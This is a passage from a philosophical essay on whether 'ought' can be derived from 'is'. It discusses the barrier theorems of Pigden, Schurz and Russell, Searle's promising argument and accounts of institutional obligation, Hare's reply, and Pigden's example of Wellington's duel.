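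Pigden's theorem generalizes this. If a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, and the argument stays valid. In symbols, if premises Γ entail a conclusion φ (Γ ⊨ φ), and a non-logical expression *E* occurs in φ but not in Γ, then Γ ⊨ φ′, where φ′ is φ with every *E* replaced by any *E*′ of the same type. Pigden calls the occurrence of *E* in φ vacuous. In disjunctive syllogism, by contrast, "ought to be shot" already appears in the premises, so Pigden can say that the premises had normative content.

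The theorem gives a quick test of the argument "Jones promised to pay Smith, so Jones ought to pay Smith". If we treat "ought to pay" as a single predicate, it doesn't occur in the premise. So if the argument were valid by logic alone, it would stay valid when we replaced "ought to pay" with "is older than". But it doesn't follow from Jones's promise that he is older than Smith, so the original inference needs something besides logic.

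The proof works only if "ought" is not a logical word like "or" and "not". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats it as one, so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Russell finds this too restrictive. She points out that nobody would object to inferring "possibly *p*" from *p* just because "possibly" doesn't appear in the premise.

Gerhard Schurz's 1997 theorem avoids this difficulty by accepting O as a logical operator. As Pigden explains it, the theorem allows "ought" to appear in the conclusion when it is absent from the premises, but what ought to be done is then arbitrary. If the premises support a conclusion that includes "we ought to smite the godless", they also support the same conclusion with "smite the godly" instead. Formally, if O does not occur in Γ and *A* is derivable from Γ, then so is the result of uniformly replacing any predicate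 within the scope of O in *A* with any other predicate that has the same number of places. In Prior's example, we could just as well conclude that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered.

Schurz's theorem holds only for deontic logics without bridge principles, which here means axioms in which the same letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of O. "Ought implies can" is a bridge principle because *p* is inside the scope of O in O*p* and outside it in ◇*p*. The replacement rule also fails in a logic that includes this axiom. If Jones can't pay, it may follow that he isn't obliged to pay, but it doesn't follow that he isn't obliged to apologise.

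Schurz also has to decide in advance which expressions are normative, and he admits that he could not formulate the problem otherwise. Russell regrets this because defenders and critics of the gap often disagree about which expressions are normative. "Promise" is an obvious example, since Searle and Flew disagree about it.

### Changing the norms while keeping the facts

Russell's alternative is to ask whether a sentence could go from true to false if the norms changed and everything else stayed the same. This test, which she develops further in her book *Barriers to entailment* (2023), does not need a list of normative words.

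To make this exact, she uses models with four parts: a set *W* of possible worlds, a non-empty subset *S* of "superb" worlds, an actual world, and a specification of which basic sentences are true in which worlds. "It ought to be the case that *p*" is true if *p* is true in every superb world. An *S*-shift changes only which worlds count as superb. A sentence is normative if an *S*-shift can turn it from true to false in at least one model, and descriptive otherwise. On this definition, "Either Jones ought to pay or it is not the case that he ought to" is descriptive, although it contains "ought" twice, because it is true whichever worlds are superb.

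According to her theorem, descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless they already rule out every change of norms that would make the conclusion false. Formally, if Γ is descriptive and φ is normative, then Γ ⊭ φ unless every *S*-shift of every model of Γ is a model of φ. To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then some model of the premises has an *S*-shift in which the conclusion is false. Because the premises are descriptive, they are still true after the shift. The shifted model therefore makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid.

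A model with two worlds shows that the report of Jones's words does not logically entail that he ought to pay. In the actual world, Jones says "I promise to pay" and keeps the money, while in the other world he says the same words and pays. If only the other world is superb, he ought to pay. If we instead make the actual world the only superb one, it is no longer true that he ought to pay, though he has still said the words.

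The theorem also accounts for the counterexamples. On Russell's definition, "P or N" is normative, because a change of norms can make it false when tea-drinking is rare. Disjunction introduction falls under the exception, since once P is true no change of norms can make "P or N" false. The premises of disjunctive syllogism, "P or N" and "not P", are not descriptive when taken together, because a change of norms can make their conjunction false. The inference from "Jones cannot pay" to "it is not the case that Jones ought to pay" also falls under the exception, because if he pays in no possible world, he pays in no superb world, however we choose the superb worlds.

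Russell had earlier tried to do without an exception. In *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), Greg Restall and Russell counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it is true, some change of norms makes it false. On this definition, "P or N" is neither descriptive nor normative. Peter Vranas objected that the equivalent sentence "If not P, then N" is the sort of premise someone would need to get from "not P" to N, so an account of the gap should classify it as normative. Russell accepted the objection.

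### How much the exception concedes

Humberstone thinks that Russell, in her treatment of disjunctive syllogism, concedes more to Prior than she appears to. Prior was asking whether we can sort individual sentences into two classes so that no valid argument leads from one to the other. Russell instead classifies the premises as a set. This amounts to classifying their conjunction, "(P or N) and not P", which is equivalent to "N and not P" and so is obviously normative. But then her theorem no longer vindicates the principle Prior attacked, and Humberstone describes her treatment as a reaction to Prior's argument rather than a refutation of it.

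He also worries that the exception is too generous. Russell's general theorem covers barriers other than the one between "is" and "ought", and Humberstone shows that one could use it to "prove" a barrier nobody believes in, between universal premises and existential conclusions. "Everything is *F*, so something is *F*" is valid in standard logic, which assumes that at least one thing exists. This inference should be a counterexample to the barrier, but it doesn't count as one because it falls under the exception.

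The worry is justified, and it applies to every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. If the premises are still true after any change of norms, then the conclusion is too, because the argument is valid. The exception requires exactly this, so every such argument falls under it and none could count against the theorem. Russell anticipates the complaint that her theorem is trivial, and replies that a simple proof suits a principle that people without training in logic find obvious. This is a fair defence of the theorem as an explanation of why the gap seems so plausible and why it fails in certain cases, but it does not make the theorem a test that Searle's argument could fail.

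*A Relevant Framework for Barriers to Entailment* (2025) uses relevance logic to respond to Russell's book. It connects the gap with the Ackermann property, a feature of some relevance logics. Applied to obligation, the property is that no conditional is valid if its "if" part doesn't contain O and its "then" part begins with O. This claim needs no exception, but it is narrower, because it doesn't cover conclusions like "P or N" and "it is not the case that Jones ought to pay", which don't begin with O.

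### Hedgehogs, beliefs and spies

None of the theorems supports the view that moral judgements are not factual, although people have often taken the gap as a sign that they aren't. Pigden's theorem applies to every non-logical word, so no non-vacuous conclusion about hedgehogs can be derived from premises that don't mention them, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about hedgehogs. Schurz's theorem holds for "Smith believes that" as well as for "it ought to be the case that". Smith can believe something false and fail to believe something true, so the logic of belief has no bridge principles either. Pigden once thought that Schurz's result supported non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, but he changed his mind when he saw how widely it applied.

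Theorems like Russell's hold for quite different subjects. With similar exceptions, no universal conclusion follows from particular premises, and no conclusion about the future follows from premises about the past. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, illustrates the first with the Cambridge spies. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add to a model, but "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there. Nobody concludes from this that general statements can't be true or false.

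In the same review, Pigden argues that the theorems are compatible with the common view that the moral facts could not differ unless some non-moral facts did too. A conditional linking a full description of the non-moral facts to the moral facts may, he says, be necessarily true without being a truth of logic, so the description need not logically entail the moral facts.

### The bridge that the theorems do not block

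The theorems also do not apply to non-deductive arguments. Magnus and Mandle borrow an example from the philosopher of science John Norton. Scientists who have melted one sample of bismuth infer the melting point of bismuth in general, but not of wax, because bismuth is an element and wax is a mixture that varies from piece to piece. The barrier between particular premises and universal conclusions does not make the inference about bismuth bad. Russell had cited this barrier as a respectable parallel to the one between "is" and "ought". Magnus and Mandle answer that scientists cross it every day by non-deductive reasoning, and that moral reasoning might do the same.

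Searle's argument needs an analytic bridge principle because the logical forms of "Jones promised" and "Jones ought to pay" do not connect them. The theorems would refute him if he had claimed that the obligation follows by logic alone. But he was arguing against Semantic Autonomy, which Pigden agrees none of the theorems establishes.

Russell's general theorem can accommodate Searle because it holds for any set of models. Suppose it is analytic that someone who promises to pay ought, as regards that promise, to pay. We should then discard every model in which Jones promised but has no such obligation, as we would one containing a married bachelor. In the remaining models, "Jones promised" is still descriptive, since no change of norms makes it false. "Jones ought to pay" is still normative, because the norms can vary in models where he promised nothing. The inference from "Jones promised"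 to "Jones ought to pay" is now valid and falls under the exception, like the inference from "Jones cannot pay". A follower of Flew would object to discarding those models, since they describe how things look to someone who rejects the institution of promising. Pigden also denies that the principle is analytic, but he argues from what people can intelligibly say about promises, not from any of these proofs.

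## How shared acceptance creates institutional duties

Logic alone does not connect Jones's words with an obligation to pay, so defenders of Searle's argument have to find the connection elsewhere. Searle later looked for it in the attitudes of groups. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010), he tried to explain how money, property and governments can exist in a world made of physical particles, and rights and obligations became central to his explanation.

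### Status functions and deontic powers

A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys things only because people accept that it has a certain status. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. In one of his examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory. The wall decays to a line of stones that anybody could step over, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat it as the boundary.

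Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, claims that every status function creates "deontic powers", his term for such things as rights, duties, permissions and authority. The president of the United States, for example, may veto legislation and has to give a State of the Union message every year. Searle thinks these powers hold societies together because people who recognise them have reasons for action that do not depend on what they want. He gives the example of promising to give a talk, which gives him a reason to do it even if he would rather stay in bed.

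In 1995 Searle thought that people create status functions by applying rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". He later allowed exceptions, such as colleagues who treat Sally as the boss by refusing to decide anything until she arrives, although no rule makes her the boss. The philosopher Barry Smith raised another difficult case, bank deposits, in an exchange with Searle that was also called *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003). Searle had suggested that a blip on a computer disk could be money. Smith objected that the blip only records the money, since nobody can buy anything with a blip. Searle now agrees, more or less, that the bank holds only a representation of the money.

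In Searle's revised theory, people create all institutional facts by representing them as already existing. American banknotes carry the words "legal tender for all debts, public and private". In his view, the officials responsible are making the notes legal tender by declaring that they are, rather than reporting a fact or giving an order.

Such a declaration works only if enough people accept it. But it is not obvious why other people's acceptance should put anyone under a duty. Searle says that deontic powers give reasons to people who recognise them, which leaves open what reason anyone else has. Hindriks objects that Searle never explains why collective acceptance might generate obligations, and finds the claim unconvincing as it stands.

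### The dollar bill, line by line

Hindriks still thinks that Searle's later theory shows how the original argument works. He analyses an institution into two rules:

- Constitutive rule: In C, X is Y.
- Status rule: Y is Z.

The constitutive rule lists the conditions (X) that something must meet in a certain context (C) to have a status (Y). The status rule defines the status by the "normative powers" (Z) that go with it. Hindriks prefers this term to "deontic powers" because he thinks Searle has too narrow a view of rights. He also drops the word "function", because he thinks a status consists entirely of such powers. This holds even for money, although being a means of exchange sounds like a function. Someone who buys a coat becomes its owner, so having money means having the power to change who owns what.

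Hindriks replaces Searle's phrase "counts as" with the Collective Acceptance Principle:

(In G, *p*) ↔ CA(G, *p*)

Here G is a group, *p* is a constitutive rule, and CA(G, *p*) means that G collectively accepts *p*. The rule is in force in G if and only if G collectively accepts it. Members accept a rule, in this sense, when they believe that things of the relevant kind have the status the rule assigns and are disposed to treat them accordingly. The principle does not hold for every proposition, since a group cannot make reindeer fly by accepting that they do.

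Hindriks applies all this to a dollar bill in nine lines, which end with the conclusion that the bill has purchasing power. He also points out that a creditor has to accept legal tender in settlement of a debt. If we put "legal tender" in place of "money", the same nine lines lead to a duty:

| Line | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal tender is what a creditor is obliged to accept in payment of a debt. | Status rule, true by definition |
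| 2 | The rule "In the United States, any note issued by the Federal Reserve is legal tender" is in force there if and only if people there collectively accept it. | Collective Acceptance Principle |
| 3 | People in the United States collectively accept this rule. | Fact about attitudes |
| 4 | Jones and his dollar bill are in the United States. | Fact |
| 5 | The Federal Reserve issued the bill. | Fact |
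| 6 | The rule is in force in the United States. | From 2 and 3 |
| 7 | Where Jones is, any note issued by the Federal Reserve is legal tender. | From 4 and 6 |
| 8 | Jones's bill is legal tender. | From 5 and 7 |
| 9 | Anyone to whom Jones owes a debt is obliged to accept the bill in payment. | From 1 and 8 |

The argument is valid. Whether it derives an "ought" from an "is" depends on whether lines 1 to 5 are all descriptive. Lines 3, 4 and 5 clearly are. Line 1 contains the word "obliged", but Hindriks does not count a definition as normative. Hage (2013), in *Juridical Acts and the Gap between Is and Ought*, objects to this sort of move, arguing that an analytic ought-sentence is still an ought-sentence. The objection does little to weaken the argument here, because a definition of legal tender doesn't put anyone under a duty. We can similarly define a serf as someone obliged to work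 on his lord's land without believing that anybody ever owed a lord such work.

That leaves line 2. Once we replace "legal tender" with its definition, line 2 implies that creditors are obliged to accept these notes if people collectively accept that creditors have this obligation. This step from people's attitudes to an obligation is easy to miss, because most people would agree that money is whatever a society accepts as money. The argument now depends on whether acceptance can create an obligation without a moral principle.

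Gerhard Schurz did not think obligations could be derived from acceptance, because a person's acceptance that an act is obligatory does not imply that it is. Hindriks replies that Schurz overlooked the difference between individual and collective acceptance. No single person can make something legal tender, but this doesn't yet explain how millions of people can do so together.

### What acceptance has to be about

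A group can be wrong about its own institutions. Barry Smith imagines that he has killed the owner of a house, buried her under concrete in the cellar and altered the records. Everyone believes the house is his, so he counts as the owner, but he isn't. Searle replies that we can call such a belief mistaken only because we have preferred criteria for counting someone as an owner. This seems right, and it shows that the principle should apply to general rules, as it does in Hindriks's version. People accept a rule about how ownership of a house is transferred, and the killer has not met its conditions.

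Collective acceptance also can't be the source of every right. Searle treats human rights as deontic powers that people have merely because others accept that being human confers a status. Hindriks objects, in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, that people have these rights even when nobody recognises them. His objection doesn't apply to dollar bills, because nobody thinks creditors had a duty to accept green pieces of paper before there was a practice of using them as money. But philosophers disagree considerably about what acceptance gives people in such cases.

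### Lewis and the two drivers

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), starts with people who have preferences and expectations but no rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* discusses his theory under rational choice, separately from theories of collective acceptance. In a simple game, for example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each has to keep left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise they crash, which is worth −10 to each.

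| | He keeps left | He keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| She keeps right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that he will keep right. Her expected payoffs are:

- Keeping right: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10
- Keeping left: (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*

Keeping right is better for her whenever *p* is greater than one half. If she has nearly always seen people keep right and puts *p* at 0.95, then keeping right is worth 0.45 to her and keeping left is worth −9.45. He reasons the same way about her. When both keep to the same side, neither would gain by switching alone, so keeping right and keeping left are both equilibria. Roughly, Lewis calls a regularity a convention when people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do, although a different regularity would also have worked. These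 facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The convention gives the driver an excellent reason to keep right, but only because she doesn't want to crash. Money works partly in this way, since Smith takes dollars because he expects shops to take them from him. Jones's promise to pay Smith five dollars is different. If Jones has nothing more to gain from Smith, paying leaves him five dollars worse off whatever Smith does, so self-interest gives him no reason to pay unless his reputation is worth more than that to him. Searle wanted a reason to pay that Jones would have regardless of self-interest.

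Lewis thought that conventions are norms. He held that there is a presumption that people ought to conform to them, because doing so serves both their own preferences and those of others. But this assumes a bridge principle that doesn't follow from the payoffs, namely that, other things being equal, people ought to do what serves the preferences of others.

### Hart and the practice of criticism

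In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules are more than habits or threats. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had explained law as orders backed by force. Hart replied that a gunman's victim is obliged to hand over his wallet but has no obligation to do so. He also argued that rules can't be reduced to predictions about behaviour. *Hart, Rawls, Searle* discusses his example of an observer who reports only that cars usually stop when a traffic light turns red, and so misses that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop.

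On Hart's account, a social rule exists in a group when most members behave in a certain way and use that behaviour as a standard for criticising themselves and others. If many people go to the cinema on Saturdays but nobody criticises those who stay at home, this is only a habit. Hart adds that people speak of an obligation only when the pressure to follow a rule is serious, which is why rules of grammar don't create obligations.

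Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), objected that people often claim duties where no social rule exists. A vegetarian may say that we have a duty not to kill animals for food, even though she knows that most people around her eat meat and see nothing wrong with it. Even where a practice exists, people argue about duties that go beyond it. Churchgoers may agree that men must take off their hats in church but disagree about whether a baby boy must take off his bonnet. If the duty consisted in shared behaviour and criticism, they should conclude that there is no duty in the disputed case, yet each side thinks the other is mistaken. Dworkin also pointed out that people can all condemn lying without believing that their agreement makes it wrong.

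Hart conceded much of this in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. He accepted that his account does not explain individual or group morality, but he kept it for conventional rules, which people accept partly because others conform to them. These included ordinary customs and some important legal rules, such as the rule judges use to identify valid law.

The narrower account still covers legal tender, which is a clearly conventional rule. But Dworkin also distinguished reporting that a group has a rule from asserting the rule oneself, and the concession does not remove that distinction. A sociologist can report that a group has a rule about hats, and the behaviour and attitudes of its members make the report true. A churchgoer who says that men *must* take off their hats makes a claim of her own. The practice may help to justify her claim, for instance because people would be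 offended if someone ignored it, but it is not the whole justification. The sociologist is in the same position as Searle's anthropologist. Hart explains what the group's rule is and how its members use it, but not why they are right to think that someone who breaks it deserves criticism.

### Gilbert and the standing to demand

Margaret Gilbert (2022) offers an explanation of this last point in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*. Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta has what Gilbert calls the "standing" to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping, which a bystander does not obviously have. For Gilbert, saying that Marta has the standing to demand that José keep walking is the same as saying that he owes it to her. If he wants to go home, he needs her agreement.

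Gilbert explains Marta's standing through a joint commitment, which two or more people create together and none can cancel alone. In the simplest case, each openly expresses readiness for the commitment to be in place, and this is common knowledge. As a co-author of the commitment, Marta has helped determine what both of them ought to do, so she can call José to order if he does something else. The terms can be loose. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they commit to walking together for as long as it suits them both, she can stop whenever she likes.

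In earlier work that Hindriks draws on, Gilbert extends this account to social rules. A population has a social rule if and only if its members jointly accept a requirement to act a certain way in certain circumstances. They don't have to know one another, and often they need only go along with the rule. Hindriks argues that this account of social rules gives the Collective Acceptance Principle the support it needs. People can't jointly accept that dollar bills are legal tender without understanding what legal tender is, so in accepting the rule they also accept the duties the term implies. Everything that goes into a joint commitment is a psychological fact, and Gilbert claims we can know a priori that a joint commitment creates an obligation.

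Gilbert accepts some surprising consequences of her view. Burglars who have agreed to rob a house together owe it to one another to turn up, and each has the standing to complain if another stays at home. Gilbert thinks they have this standing even though they should not make such complaints or give in to them. Hindriks reports that she also argues that coerced promises create obligations. So if Hart's gunman made his victim promise to bring more money tomorrow, the victim would owe it to him to do so. These claims are easier to believe given that Gilbert is not talking about the moral "ought". The "ought" of a joint commitment outweighs the parties' personal inclinations, but moral considerations can outweigh it, and she leaves open whether morality requires people to honour their joint commitments.

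A more serious difficulty is that a joint commitment binds only its parties, whereas the rule about legal tender is supposed to bind every creditor in the United States. Suppose a creditor has said openly for years that he will have nothing to do with paper money, which is the opposite of expressing readiness. Gilbert could say that he joined the commitment by living among people who use dollars, but then "readiness" would mean very little. Hage distinguishes obligations, which arise from events such as making a promise, from duties, which come with a role. Joint commitment explains what José owes Marta better than it explains the duties a creditor has merely because he is a creditor.

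### Bratman's demand for a principle

The American philosopher Michael Bratman denies that people who act together always owe one another anything. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he builds shared intentions out of individuals' plans. If two people share an intention to travel to Boston together, each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together, and each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does. These facts are more or less out in the open between them. If one of them then deliberately fails to board the plane, he is irrational, other things being equal. Bratman treats whether he has also violated an obligation to the other as a separate question. He thinks a general connection between shared intention and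 obligation would need a substantive norm that someone has to defend.

Bratman (2008) describes several cases in which he thinks people plausibly act together without such obligations. Two fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated individualism, sing together after each has told the other "no obligations". In another case, one person coerces the other into taking part, and in the most extreme case the shared activity is ethnic cleansing.

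To explain the obligations that do exist, Bratman often appeals to T. M. Scanlon's Principle of Fidelity. In Hindriks's simplified version, if A assures B that she will do something, she must do it unless B consents to her not doing it or she has some special justification. This is a moral principle, not a definition, and Hindriks admits that if promises create obligations only in combination with it, then the Collective Acceptance Principle is false and Searle's argument fails. Part of the argument would remain, because we could define promising as a way of giving assurance, with collective acceptance determining which words give it. Jones would still have promised, but we would need the Principle of Fidelity to conclude that he ought to pay. The principle would not explain obligations involving legal tender, where the creditor may not have assured anybody of anything. Bratman has suggested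 to Hindriks that a principle of fair play might explain the obligations in some such cases.

Gilbert replies that the obligations of promising have two features that a moral principle does not explain. First, someone who makes two promises and can keep only one still has both obligations, whereas she thinks a moral requirement can lapse when it conflicts with another. For example, Jane has to help a child who has hurt its arm, but before she reaches the child, an elderly woman collapses with an apparent heart attack. According to Gilbert, Jane is then no longer obliged to help the child immediately. Second, if Jones promises to pay Smith, he owes the money *to Smith*, who has a right to it. The Principle of Fidelity makes an exception for special justifications, so if Jones has an excellent reason not to pay, Smith's claim disappears along with the obligation. Gilbert thinks the claim should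 remain.

The argument about Jane is weak. Her obligation to the child may be pro tanto, and then the woman's heart attack outweighs it without cancelling it. Hindriks mentions this kind of reply but says only that critics would have to work it out in more detail. Smith's right is harder for Bratman to explain, at least with the current Principle of Fidelity, but a defender could rewrite the principle so that a special justification outweighs Smith's claim without cancelling it. Standing could also come from something other than joint commitment. If a stranger steps on Marta's foot, she can tell him to get off, and he seems to owe it to *her* to do so, although they have no joint commitment.

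Gilbert could say that the two singers have a joint commitment that either can end at will, much like Patty and Fred. But that leaves so little obligation that the case hardly supports her against Bratman. Marta and José are a better case for her, if they agreed to walk to the bank but each secretly plans to sabotage the walk, Marta by starting a quarrel and José by complaining about his knee. Gilbert holds that reaching the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, answers that neither intends to get there, so the supposed goal would not explain their behaviour in the direct way an intention would. He grants that their agreement may create obligations, but insists that we would have to defend a norm to show that it does. He seems right about how to explain their behaviour. For promises, though, the obligation matters more than the intention,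 since we do not release Jones from his promise just because he never meant to keep it.

Much of Gilbert's evidence consists of judgements about what people ordinarily understand when they act together. *Intuitions about joint commitment* tested such judgements by presenting controlled scenarios to people without philosophical training. Their answers hinted at links between commitment and joint action, but did not support the view that joint action requires commitment. The study concludes that intuitions alone may be a poor basis for a theory of joint action. This is also a reason for caution about Bratman's singers.

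### A creditor who refuses the bill

Suppose Jones offers Smith five one-dollar bills and Smith turns them down because he dislikes paper money. Lewis can point out that refusing is against Smith's interests, as long as Smith expects shops to take the bills. If Smith expects the currency to collapse tomorrow, that reason disappears. Either way, Lewis has not shown that Smith owes Jones anything. Hart can say that Smith has broken a rule of his society and that other people will criticise him for it. This establishes a practice-relative duty, but Smith can admit he has that duty and still deny that he should take the money.

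Hindriks's derivation also easily establishes this practice-relative duty. If "obliged" means "obliged by the rules in force", line 2 is hard to deny, because a rule needs little more than the group's acceptance to be in force. But if the last line is meant to give Smith a reason that doesn't depend on his caring about the rules, line 2 needs Gilbert's theory. Her theory would establish a duty owed to particular people, who have the standing to demand that Smith perform it, but only if he is party to the commitment. She does not claim that the duty is moral. Her case for the debt itself is stronger, because Jones gave Smith his word. Bratman can agree that Jones owes Smith the money, but he would call the obligation moral and explain it by the assurance that Jones gave.

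## How an ought within a practice differs from a moral ought

R. M. Hare replied to Searle in *The Promising Game* (1964), concentrating on the rule that turns Jones's words into a duty. Hare thought Jones could treat his promise as Smith treats the dollar bills, admitting what the rules require and still refusing to comply.

### Hare's two readings of the rule

Searle compared promising with baseball, where a player who meets certain factual conditions is out, and a player who is out is obliged to leave the field. Hare combines these into the rule that whenever a player meets the conditions, he is obliged to leave the field. People can easily mistake this rule for the statement "In baseball, whenever a player meets the conditions, he is obliged to leave the field". That statement is a tautology, because baseball is by definition the game with those rules. Hare's rule is a rule for playing,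 and a player who follows it has to walk off the field. A tautology, or a rule about the use of words, could at most require him to talk in a certain way.

Hare treats promising in the same way. He merges Searle's premises 1a and 2a into the rule that, in conditions C, anyone who says "I hereby promise to pay" undertakes an obligation to pay. If we add "in the institution of promising", the rule is true by definition. Without those words, it might be a report that English speakers have this expression and are ready to follow its rules, in which case only the anthropologist's conclusion follows. Or the person stating the rule might be endorsing the principle that people who say such words ought to do as they said. Then it follows that Jones ought to pay, but Searle's argument contains a moral premise.

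Searle could have made his argument without the word "promise" by saying that anyone who says "I hereby undertake an obligation to pay" undertakes an obligation to pay. This looks undeniable because the same words appear twice. Hare answers that, in general, saying something does not make it so. If the repetition made the sentence true, conditions C would be unnecessary, but a person who says the words under duress or while insane undertakes no obligation.

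Hare also imagines people who already talk about obligations, such as the obligation to feed one's children, but cannot take one on by speaking. When somebody proposes that they start, the others say they don't see how anyone could acquire an obligation just by saying some words. To persuade them, he must get them to accept a new principle, that a person who says "I hereby undertake an obligation" to do something is obliged to do it. Accepting it gives them more than a new way of talking, because they will have to *do* things they did not have to do before.

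Hare agrees that nobody could make a promise if nobody thought that people ought to keep promises, but it is enough that many people accept this principle. Others can then use the word "promise" without accepting the principle, as an anarchist can talk about "property". Even a Machiavellian politician who sees no duty to keep his promises can make them, as long as his views are not too widely known. Hare compares him to an opponent of blood sports who rides with the hunt and helps the fox escape whenever he safely can, since both men are pretending but not contradicting themselves.

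Searle claims that anyone who recognises something as a promise has already granted that, other things being equal, the promiser ought to keep it. The politician is a problem for this claim because he knows he promised but doesn't grant this. His case also suggests that Hare attacked too much of Searle's argument, since everybody, including the politician, agrees that he made a promise. *Promising, Prescribing and Playing-Along* (1969) makes a similar complaint about several of Searle's critics. It accepts that Searle's reasoning is fallacious but finds an "excess of zeal" in attempts to locate the fallacy in the step from saying the words to making a promise.

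### Godwin and the Duke of Wellington

Hare believed that moral judgements are a kind of prescription, and his article relies on this theory. Pigden thinks the good idea behind what he calls the "prescriptivist rhetoric" can be stated without the theory. If a principle is analytic, nobody can deny it without misunderstanding either its words or the practice they belong to. So to show that the principle that promises bind is not analytic, we only need to find someone who understood promising and denied that promises bind.

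Pigden's example is William Godwin, who argues in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) that a promise rarely makes a difference to what I ought to do. On his view, whatever I have promised to do is right, wrong or indifferent, and very few actions are indifferent. If it is right, I ought to do it because it is just, whether or not I promised. If it is wrong, I ought not to do it, however solemnly I promised.

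Godwin's argument about promises is unconvincing, because most promises concern things that would otherwise be optional, like giving five dollars to Smith. He can dismiss these cases only because he thinks that some use of the money is nearly always best. But Pigden needs Godwin's view only to be intelligible. Searle might reply that competent speakers sometimes deny conceptual truths. Many people who can use both words will deny that a square is a rectangle. But they change their minds when someone reminds them what a rectangle is. Reminding Godwin what a promise is could not change his mind, because he already describes promises as we do.

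Pigden suspects that readers resist this conclusion because they themselves take part in the practice of promising, so he makes the same argument about duelling, a practice that has died out. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Prime Minister, was trying to pass a bill to give Catholics civil rights. The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused him of using a show of Protestant zeal to conceal a plan to bring in "Popery", and refused to apologise. Wellington challenged him to a duel.

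| Step | The promise | The challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Wellington called on Winchilsea to give him the satisfaction that one gentleman owes another. |
| 2 | Jones promised to pay Smith. | Wellington issued a valid challenge to a duel. |
| 3 | Jones undertook an obligation to pay. | Wellington placed Winchilsea under an obligation to apologise or fight. |
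| 4 | Jones is under an obligation to pay. | Winchilsea was under an obligation to apologise or fight. |
| 5 | Jones ought to pay. | Winchilsea ought to have apologised or fought. |

The argument about the duel also needs an "other things being equal" clause. Winchilsea would have had no such obligation if he had been blind or infirm, or if he had been Wellington's commanding officer on active service. Wellington could not have challenged George IV, whatever the king had said about him, because he was the king's subject.

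Winchilsea did both. He met Wellington, fired into the air and then apologised. Many people approved of Wellington's challenge, but many others thought duelling was barbaric. These critics knew what a challenge was and what it demanded, so they were not misusing any words when they denied that a man ought to meet one. Godwin had written that it takes more courage to refuse a challenge, and let everyone call you a coward, than to go to "a scene of deliberate murder". But none of them could sensibly deny that *according to the rules of duelling* Winchilsea ought to have apologised or fought. Pigden concludes that Jones's promise, too, establishes only what he ought to do according to the rules of promising. To derive a moral ought, Searle would need to add that people morally ought to follow those rules.

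Pigden thinks this objection damages Searle's argument more than the Thomsons' criticism of "other things are equal" does. Searle's fallback conclusion, that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal, survives that criticism. Pigden regards this conclusion as a substantive moral claim, which Godwin would have rejected, so deriving it from the promise would still bridge the is-ought gap. The duel example blocks this derivation too, because people who condemned duelling denied even the qualified claim that Winchilsea ought to fight or apologise unless something defeated the obligation.

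### Searle's appeal to consent

Searle had anticipated a similar objection, that on his account any institution could impose any obligation on anyone if people set it up that way. In *Speech Acts* he answered that the notion of an obligation is "an essentially contractual one", so no one can have an obligation without in some sense accepting it. Jones accepted his obligation by promising, but Winchilsea accepted nothing when Wellington challenged him. On this view Winchilsea had no obligation, even under the rules of duelling, so the parallel with Jones fails.

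Pigden calls this supposed conceptual truth a "convenient fiction". His first counterexample is Orestes, who was obliged to avenge his father by killing Clytemnestra, but also to spare her because she was his mother. He had consented to neither obligation. Pigden also quotes Hume's essay "Of the Original Contract", written against philosophers who derived political obligation from consent. Hume observed that subjects everywhere, even in Holland and England, supposed they were born owing obedience to their sovereign, much as they owed reverence to their parents.

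Searle could reply that all these people were wrong about their obligations, but his claim was about the *notion* of obligation. If whole nations apply that notion where nobody has consented, consent is probably not part of it. That reply would also fit poorly with his later theory, in which a group's acceptance creates duties.

Even if Searle were right about the notion of consent, appealing to it would not save the argument. Suppose Winchilsea had joined a club whose members undertake to answer every challenge. He would then have consented and would clearly have an obligation under the club's rules. But people who thought duelling barbaric would hardly have changed their minds about whether he ought to duel the Prime Minister. Searle might say that Winchilsea would have a genuine obligation, which the wrongness of duelling outweighs. That may be true, but it does not follow from the facts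 about the club.

### Whether anyone could decline to promise

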